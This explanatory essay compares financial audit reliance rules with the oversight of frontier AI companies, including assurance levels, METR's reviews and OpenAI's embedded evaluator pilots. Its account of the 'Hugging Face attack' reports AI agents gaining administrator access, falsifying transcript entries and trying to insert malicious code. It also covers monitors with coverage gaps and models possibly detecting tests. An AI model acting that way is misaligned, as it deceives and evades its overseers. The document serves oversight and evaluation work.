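An outside auditor can check only a small part of a large company directly. For the rest, the auditor uses the company's own tests, its internal auditors' findings or another audit firm's work. *Reliance* means using another party's work as evidence for one's own conclusion. Financial auditors have unusually detailed rules about reliance, because a multinational may have subsidiaries in 50 countries and its auditor can't count the stock in all of them.

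### Supervise the work or divide the responsibility

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the US. Suppose one firm signs the opinion on a company's accounts and another audits its Brazilian subsidiary. Under those standards, the signing firm, or *lead auditor*, can either supervise the Brazilian work and answer for the whole opinion, or state in its report that the two firms have divided the responsibility.

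Under PCAOB's *AS 1201*, supervision goes roughly as follows:

1. The lead auditor tells the other firm in writing what to examine, which risks it has identified there and how large an error it can tolerate.
2. The other firm describes the tests it plans to run, and the lead auditor changes them if necessary.
3. The other firm confirms in writing whether it followed the instructions, and explains any departures.
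4. The lead auditor reviews the other firm's records of its work and decides whether it needs more evidence.

The lead auditor must supervise more closely when the subsidiary is riskier or the other firm is less skilled, and it may design the tests itself. If the Brazilian firm supervises a third firm, the lead auditor must evaluate that supervision. One named partner at the lead auditor keeps primary responsibility for the audit, however much others help.

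Dividing responsibility takes less supervision but more disclosure. Under PCAOB's *AS 1206*, the lead auditor must name the other firm and disclose how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets and revenue. In the model wording, the lead auditor's opinion on the subsidiary is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". PCAOB's *AS 1205*, the older standard, explained that this disclosure only shows which auditor covered which part and isn't a warning about the accounts.

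A lead auditor can divide responsibility with another firm only under certain conditions. The other firm must confirm that it is independent, licensed and working to PCAOB standards, and the lead auditor must establish that the other firm knows the relevant rules. The lead auditor must also ensure that someone tests how the subsidiary's accounts fit into the group's, including any transactions between the two. If these conditions aren't met, the lead auditor must do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or resign.

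A lead auditor can also leave only a limited amount of the work to others. PCAOB's *AS 2101* requires a firm to compare the risks in its own part of the audit with those in the parts other firms examine. A firm ordinarily can't be the lead auditor if the firms it has divided responsibility with audit more than half of the company's assets or revenue.

Dividing responsibility is "relatively uncommon" among firms, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Granting Approval of Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2022).

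International rules give auditors only the first option. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2022) makes the partner in charge of a group audit "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting its requirements. The partner must be involved enough in the other auditors' work to judge whether their conclusions are sound. The group auditor's report can't mention those auditors unless a law requires it.

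The international standard also deals with *aggregation risk*, the chance that small errors add up to a large one. Suppose an error of $10 million would matter to a group's investors. If the auditors of five subsidiaries each tolerate errors of up to $4 million, the group's accounts could be wrong by $20 million without any of them objecting. The group auditor therefore sets a stricter limit for each subsidiary. Minor weaknesses in AI monitoring can add up in the same way.

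If managers restrict access so severely that the auditor can't form an opinion, the audit partner must turn down the work or resign. Where the law doesn't allow that, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion. Listed companies need an audit opinion, so they have a strong reason to open their records. An AI company that refuses an assessor access usually loses much less.

Even with detailed rules, lead auditors often supervise badly. SEC staff still see shortcomings in how lead auditors plan, supervise and evaluate other firms' work, according to the SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*. Some lead auditors had used substantial work by affiliated firms that weren't registered with the PCAOB.

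A lead AI assessor could either supervise the other assessors and sign for all the work, or openly divide the responsibility with them. Supervision works only if the lead understands the others' work, and an expert in corporate governance may not be able to judge research on a model's internal activity. In that case, dividing the responsibility would be more honest. But unless one assessor acts as lead, nobody has a duty to look for failures that develop between the assessors' areas. Four assessors with separate assignments, like OpenAI's embedded evaluators, could each be right about their own area and miss such a failure.

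### A client's own auditors

An external auditor can also use the work of a client's internal auditors, but it can't divide responsibility with them. Under the PCAOB's rules, the external auditor must judge whether the internal auditors are competent and objective. For example, it considers whether they have direct access to the board and whether the board oversees decisions about their employment. It must also test some of their work.

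How far an external auditor can rely on a client's internal auditors depends on the subject. Internal auditors can do much of the checking on routine matters, such as whether the company bought the equipment in its records. If an item is material and depends heavily on judgement, such as the value of a disputed asset, the external auditor has to do some of the testing itself. British rules are stricter in one respect and don't let external auditors use a client's internal auditors as their own assistants.

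An AI auditor could follow the same pattern. It might accept internal audit's evidence that analysts completed their training, after checking a few records. But it should run its own seeded tests of whether the monitors catch escapes, because the company has much more to lose from a bad result there. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit alone too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

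### Suppliers and carve-outs

Companies outsource a lot of work to suppliers, and a supplier with a thousand customers can't let every customer's auditor inspect it. Instead, it hires one auditor to examine its controls and write a report that its customers' auditors can use. In the US, accountants call these System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

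Suppose an AI company pays a logging firm to store the records of its agents' activity, and the logging firm rents its servers from a cloud provider. The logging firm's auditor can treat the cloud provider in either of two ways:

- Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also examines the relevant controls at the cloud provider.
- Under the *carve-out method*, the report describes the service the cloud provider performs but leaves its controls out.

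With a carve-out, the AI company's auditor can read a clean report on the logging firm even though nobody has checked who at the cloud provider can delete the logs. The report discloses the carve-out, but the auditor has to notice it, get a separate report on the cloud provider, and compare the two. If the first report assumes that the cloud provider restricts access to its disks, the second should contain a test of that control.

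SOC reports also list controls that the customer must operate. For example, the logging firm may expect the AI company to cancel the accounts of departing staff. If the AI company doesn't, former employees could still reach the logs, even though the logging firm's report is correct.

The period a report covers can leave another gap. If the report covers the nine months to September but the AI company needs assurance for the whole year, the supplier's managers may write a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. For the last three months, the auditor then has only the managers' statement to rely on.

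### PwC and Facebook

In 2011, Facebook agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms.

In each of the first three assessments, PwC found Facebook's privacy controls "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The third assessment covered the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the data might have come from as many as 87 million people.

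PwC had framed its work as an opinion on a statement by Facebook's management that the privacy programme was effective. An assessor can give such an opinion carefully and still examine mainly the controls that management chose to describe. If nobody has thought of a control, it doesn't appear in the description, so the assessor has nothing to test.

PwC did notice one weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. Facebook gave phone manufacturers and other device makers special access to users' data once they passed a certification process, but PwC noted that Facebook had provided little evidence of checking what they asserted in that process. The FTC was therefore relying on PwC, which was relying on Facebook, which may have been relying on the device makers' word.

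PwC included the caveat in a report that went to the FTC, but its overall verdict was still favourable, and a busy reader could easily stop at the verdict. It is unclear whether the device makers' access broke the settlement, because Facebook argued that they counted as "service providers", which the settlement allowed.

In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and a new order with much stricter rules for assessments. Under the order that the FTC (2019) filed in court:

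- The assessor must identify the specific evidence behind its findings, including documents, samples, tests and interviews, and explain why that evidence is sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and must not misrepresent any.
- Each quarter, Facebook must give the assessor a list of its privacy decisions on new or changed products, with a written review of each one that poses a material risk.
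- The FTC can reject Facebook's choice of assessor, and the assessor must hand over its documents within ten days if the FTC asks for them.

The FTC (2019) said when it announced the settlement that the assessor also must not "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management". Because of the word "primarily", an assessor could still accept management's word on many points if it had other evidence for most of its findings. The duty to explain why the evidence is sufficient is probably more useful, because a reader can then see which findings rest on a single interview.

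The quarterly list lets the assessor draw its own sample of decisions. But Facebook compiles the list, so the assessor would still have to check it against another source, such as records of software releases.

Protiviti, a consulting firm, did the first assessment under the new order and stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. It found gaps and weaknesses but concluded that Facebook had laid the foundations for improvement, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. These findings seem more useful to a regulator than another clean verdict. But Protiviti was a different firm assessing a new programme, so we can't tell from its findings how much difference the rule on management's assertions made.

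### What an AI auditor takes on trust

An AI audit can also produce a favourable verdict that depends heavily on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make this visible. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and has to assume less:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
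| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells it | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | That the areas it samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That its monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware suppliers |
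| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade verification or break well-studied encryption | Those new methods |

Suppose a company claims that its monitors cover every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the monitoring policy, interview the person in charge and report that it found no glaring inconsistencies. At AAL-2, it could also compare sampled logs with records of how the company allocates its computing power, and ask staff in other departments which agents they use.

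An AAL-3 auditor could continuously see the company's computing use and would have the authority to examine anything, so an unmonitored group of agents should show up as unexplained computing use. At AAL-4, several separate teams would also inspect sites without notice and check the hardware, in case the company had falsified its records.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the most important for a board today. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's formal statements, much as PwC did. At AAL-2, the auditor still uses the company's documents for orientation but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the company has released.

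Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they describe these estimates as very uncertain.

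They also warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal model with far broader permissions. Or it might test a model with a safety filter that the company later relaxes. An accurate audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have missed the internal cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

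When an auditor brings in specialists, Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, as in international financial auditing. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. It would also help to limit how much a lead auditor can leave to others, as financial auditing does.

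Each level combines the length of the audit, the depth of access and the breadth of the subject, which won't always increase together. An auditor could have full access to one model's internals and almost none to the minutes of the meetings that approved its release. A single level for the whole audit would be misleading, so auditors should probably give a level for each main finding. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit, and a company could take advantage of the word "audit".

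*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that might do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Nobody has shown that auditors using these levels catch more problems. But a board can already use the third column of the table by asking any assessor to list what it took on trust.

### Findings that lapse

A financial auditor signs an opinion on accounts for a year that has ended, and those accounts don't change afterwards. AI systems do, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check different things at different speeds:

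| What can change | How the auditor keeps up |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, incident procedures | A deep review once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | A review whenever one occurs |
| A model's behaviour, settings and patterns of use | Continuous automated monitoring |

The auditor would state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how users reach it. The auditor would also define in advance which changes are large enough to matter. If one occurs, the finding would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it. A simpler version is to give each finding an expiry date.

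For example, an auditor might conclude that a company's monitors catch at least 85% of planted misconduct by its coding agent. The auditor could state that this finding holds only if the company uses the same model, the agent has no new tools and the monitors read every session. If the company then lets the agent send email, the second condition fails. The monitors may work as well as before, but nobody has tested them on email, so the board should stop relying on the 85% figure.

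Findings with many conditions would lapse often. If a finding depends on 20 conditions and each has an independent 2% chance of failing in any month, the chance that all of them still hold is 0.98^20, or about 67%, after one month and about 30% after three. An auditor could reduce lapses by ignoring small changes, but Brundage and colleagues point out that there is no agreement yet on which changes are small. Their comparison with aviation and information security, where approvals already depend on continuing conditions, is only partly reassuring because AI companies change their systems much more often.

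Someone also has to notice when a condition fails. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, which again means relying on the company. Automated monitoring can detect a new model version or a changed setting without anyone's help. It is much less likely to detect a false assumption about what the model can do, such as the one OpenAI made before the Hugging Face attack. To catch false assumptions, an auditor needs to repeat its tests from time to time, even if nothing appears to have changed.

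### METR's review of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which means anyone can download the model and train it further. OpenAI can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run, so its tests before the release were especially important. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then checked whether it reached the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's framework.

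METR reviewed the method behind these experiments. OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an earlier model it had trained in the same way. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers at a meeting.

OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and would either help bring out the model's dangerous abilities or add to the tests of them. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits kept the advice practical but ruled out any study that would take a month, even if it was the best way to settle whether the release was safe.

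METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, and marked six as highly urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in this test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High. METR asked for extra checks. OpenAI found that the test overestimated performance and reran all the models on a corrected version.

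OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be the recommendation to set clear criteria for classing a model as High, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them. METR could therefore review how OpenAI measured the model's abilities, but it didn't know what result would have counted as dangerous.

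METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR disclosed the removal and said that its conclusions had not changed. The disclosure helps, but readers still can't see how OpenAI's account changed between the draft and the final paper.

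METR could answer for its judgement of the method and its view that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. It based the second view on OpenAI's published paper and what OpenAI told it, and reported no tests of its own on gpt-oss. It could not answer for whether OpenAI had run the experiments as described. METR also took no position on whether OpenAI should release the model, so a board would have been wrong to treat the review as approval.

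The review fell short of AAL-1, at which auditors test the system themselves. It was still worth doing because OpenAI improved its experiments before making an irreversible decision. The review is best understood as expert advice on a method, and METR described it similarly.

### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much better evidence. METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August 2026. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They substantially revised their report each time.

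The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. METR had proposed versions of six of these questions in an earlier post, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned repairs.

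OpenAI supplied all the main data. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, so they were a poor basis for estimating how common any behaviour was. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

The investigators then checked whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and captured a little over 90% of the activity itself. This was a good direct check on the data OpenAI had supplied.

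The copy of the message board was harder to verify. OpenAI made it on 20 July. By then, agents had obtained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, so they could have edited the board. The investigators thought significant changes were unlikely but couldn't rule them out.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but acknowledged that they often had to defer to the agents. They reported several problems:

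- One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- A third summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.
- When the investigators had a further agent review that summary, it suggested that the first account might have exaggerated how worrying the behaviour was.

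GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that their own agents had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed if the agents had. A financial auditor can't rely on another firm that isn't independent of the client, and GPT-5.6 Sol was made by the client and had taken part in the incident. Rereading a sample of the transcripts with another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to allow it. The investigators could also have used seeded tests to measure how much their agents missed.

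The investigators still had reasonable grounds for using AI agents. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of three could have read that much material in six days. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The computing alone falls within the estimated cost range for a whole AAL-1 audit, so investigating a large incident may cost far more than those estimates suggest.

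The errors affect some findings more than others. The investigators could vouch fairly confidently for the existence of the message board, the rough number of agents and the main sequence of events, because the messages and transcripts supported each other. Their estimate that about 7% of transcripts had falsified entries is less reliable, because it came from an automated search that found 96 cases but missed others, including one by the agent that had started the board. The true share is probably somewhat higher.

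The investigators have even weaker evidence for their claims about the agents' motives and how well the agents cooperated. AI agents chose and summarised many of the examples, and the investigators worried that these presented the deception too charitably or made the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators acknowledged, with unusual openness, that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stood by their conclusions, but a company's power to withhold the next invitation can affect even an assessor that, like METR here, accepts no fee.

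The investigators could not explain how training had produced the behaviour. They could study what the main model's agents had done, but couldn't test what the agents would do under different instructions because OpenAI had deactivated the model. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

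## What embedded evaluators may see, ask and publish

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and the transcripts OpenAI supplied. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised future evaluators much more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, and pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

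An employee can usually search the company's code, read colleagues' Slack conversations, ask questions of the people sitting nearby, and come back next month to see what has changed. The agreements that followed give evaluators only some of these abilities.

### What an evaluator can answer for

An evaluator can answer for a claim only if it had enough access to discover the claim was false if it was. Suppose a company claims that its models have never tried to switch off a monitor during internal use. An outsider who tests the finished model for a week can honestly report no such attempt in those tests, but any earlier attempts would be in logs the outsider never opened, so the report is weak evidence for the company's claim.

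Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests come too late to catch harm during internal use, as Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

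Access to training records also matters. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that has studied whether models resist being shut down. If a model does well on a shutdown test, evaluators can tell only from the training data whether the company trained it to pass that test. Without the data, they might mistake behavior trained for the test for a safe disposition.

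An evaluator without access can rely on the company's claims and disclose that it did. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's training and expected abilities. Only OpenAI could answer for the accuracy of those assertions, though METR could still answer for its own reasoning.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it would host evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make models misbehave), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

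Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's". They can watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, speak to staff, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Verifying those commitments would make the work an audit of Anthropic as well as of its models. Anthropic also stated that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

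This promise is broader than those in OpenAI's later agreements, but much vaguer. Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working out many of the details and that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund that paid pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as money for building evaluation capacity, but Accenture describes it as investment in AI safety in general, so the combined sum can't be treated as a $2 billion budget for evaluating Anthropic.

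The two companies do other business together. They run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wanted three conditions:

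- Advanced AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them.
- No payment or reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Even if its fee for the evaluation is fixed, it could lose other income if its evaluators published something that drove customers away from Anthropic. It also has some reason to be strict, because the deal isn't exclusive and a reputation for leniency could make it less useful to the other developers it wants to evaluate. But those developers would also be choosing their evaluator, and some might prefer a lenient one.

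Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would fund its own work. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Unpaid work can come with conditions. Tom's Guide reports that when METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

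### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. According to ITPro, OpenAI offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". In practice, each assessor negotiated a different package.

The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, quoted at length in the Substack newsletter thezvi, as well as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash means the point is unclear from these sources and the press reports discussed below.

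| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Do models try to subvert the means of aligning and controlling them, and would anyone detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training? | What happens inside models during training? |
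| **Duration** | Four months, with a team of six | – | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | – |
| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; their raw reasoning; selected evaluations; many transcripts; safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
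| **Staff contact** | Employees OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| **Publication** | Two reports, after any redactions | Findings, after any redactions | One report, after any redactions, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| **Main audience** | The public | – | OpenAI and the public; the board's safety committee gets the full version | OpenAI's own researchers |

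Within the run, METR can set its own priorities, follow up what it finds and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR's separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors would matter most to a board that relies on them, but the two sides had only preliminarily agreed to it because they had yet to settle its scope.

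thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore establish that a monitor works well without learning that a manager had exempted a project from it. Transluce's planned follow-up should come a little closer, since it would include information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release models.

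### Who an evaluator may talk to

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone outside the approved list approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI also approves the members of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

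Approved interview lists make it harder to find out about problems nobody has thought to ask about. Suppose five of a company's 500 researchers know that a monitor has been failing, and the company approves 30 researchers for interviews. If it chose them at random, the list would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of the five. A company trying to be helpful would raise that chance by listing people who know the monitors well, and one with something to hide would lower it.

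Now suppose any employee could approach the evaluators privately, and each of the five had a 30% chance of doing so. The chance that the evaluators would hear of the problem would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If employees knew that the company would join the conversation, and each one's chance of coming forward fell to 5%, the evaluators' chance of hearing would fall to about 23%. These figures are invented, and colleagues wouldn't really decide independently whether to speak up, but the example shows why the rule about unlisted employees may matter more than the length of the list.

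Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. In her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors can really talk to employees, and none has access to its internal Slack. Slack would be useful because people write there without an evaluator in mind. A complaint that an analyst posts the day an alert breaks is often better evidence than what the analyst remembers three months later.

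### From a conversation to a published sentence

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless it establishes that information independently or the company formally vouches for it in an *attestation*.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions to an Apollo evaluator that a monitor skipped very long sessions of an internal coding agent for three weeks. This matters to Apollo because it is assessing whether models attempted subversion during internal use. Under the terms reported so far, the finding could travel like this:

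1. The evaluator writes down what the engineer said but can't publish it yet.
2. Apollo asks for the monitor's records from those weeks. If the records show the gap, Apollo no longer needs the conversation as evidence.
3. OpenAI can withhold records because sharing them is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold them merely because they look bad.
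4. Without the records, Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation.
5. If OpenAI attests, Apollo drafts its sentence and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential details. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The public might eventually read one of three sentences, invented here:

| What OpenAI does | What Apollo publishes |
|---|---|
| Provides the records or an attestation | "For three weeks, the monitor did not read sessions longer than 200,000 tokens, about 4% of the total." |
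| Attests but redacts the details | "For part of the period, the monitor did not read some sessions." |
| Declines to attest | "OpenAI declined to attest to information about the monitor's coverage, so we cannot rule out subversion in internal use." |

The second sentence may be the least useful, because it could describe a gap of one hour or three weeks. Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions, and it would need to do so here. The third sentence is more useful than it looks, because a director or regulator who reads it will know what to ask OpenAI next. They wouldn't know this if Apollo wrote only that OpenAI had declined "one attestation".

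There is a reasonable case for attestation. The engineer may have misremembered, or may not know that a second monitor read the long sessions. An attestation also makes OpenAI accountable for the claim, so if it later proves false, the company can't blame one employee's casual remark.

The engineer bears most of the risk, because a request for an attestation could expose them if few people know about the gap. Apollo can protect its source by asking for a wide range of monitoring records and finding the gap there, but only if OpenAI provides the records.

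### Redactions and disputes

Transluce has published the most complete terms. It keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It has also promised to list the extra access it asked for, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and what difference that made.

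The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. A company's newest models are often internal, and it may use them for months with broad permissions before anyone outside can try them. If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations worked well on released models and badly on an unreleased one, the public would read only about the good results.

Transluce will give OpenAI's safety committee its complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. The committee therefore gets information that management hasn't edited, which it seems to have lacked before the Hugging Face attack. If the report describes a serious fault and nothing happens, the directors can't claim they weren't told.

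However, the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge of these disputes. If it sides with the executives, Transluce's main remaining option is to say publicly that OpenAI restricted its work.

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits it worked under "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. The right gives OpenAI a reason to share evidence, because Apollo can report a refusal. But an evaluator can only disclose gaps it knows about. If OpenAI never mentions a second set of logs, Apollo won't know to request them, and its list of limitations will be incomplete through no fault of its own.

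### The dispute over the pledge

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each one different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticises come largely from the assessors' own announcements.

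In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. The three have since voiced concern that OpenAI is retreating from its pledge on embedded evaluators.

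Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule while also wanting to limit what evaluators learn. There isn't enough public evidence to say whether the dismissals were justified. Justified or not, they could discourage other staff, as thezvi also suggests. An engineer who knows that OpenAI dismissed the investigators' technical contact will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator, even if they have permission to talk.

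Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they had to negotiate when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job.

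His distinction is useful. An evaluator with a specific job can usually say whether the claim it was given holds up, but it is much less likely to discover that the company should have been worried about something else. OpenAI misjudged what to worry about before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's replies concern the depth of access more than its breadth. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told public radio that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. All of this may be accurate, but Altman's pledge set its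 own standard, and OpenAI doesn't claim in any of these replies that the pilots meet it.

### Reasons for limiting access

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to hold some things back. Its code and training methods are valuable to competitors, and every person with access is another target for spies and thieves. Internal messages also contain personal information about staff and confidential information about customers. Employees might stop writing candidly on Slack if they thought an outsider would quote them.

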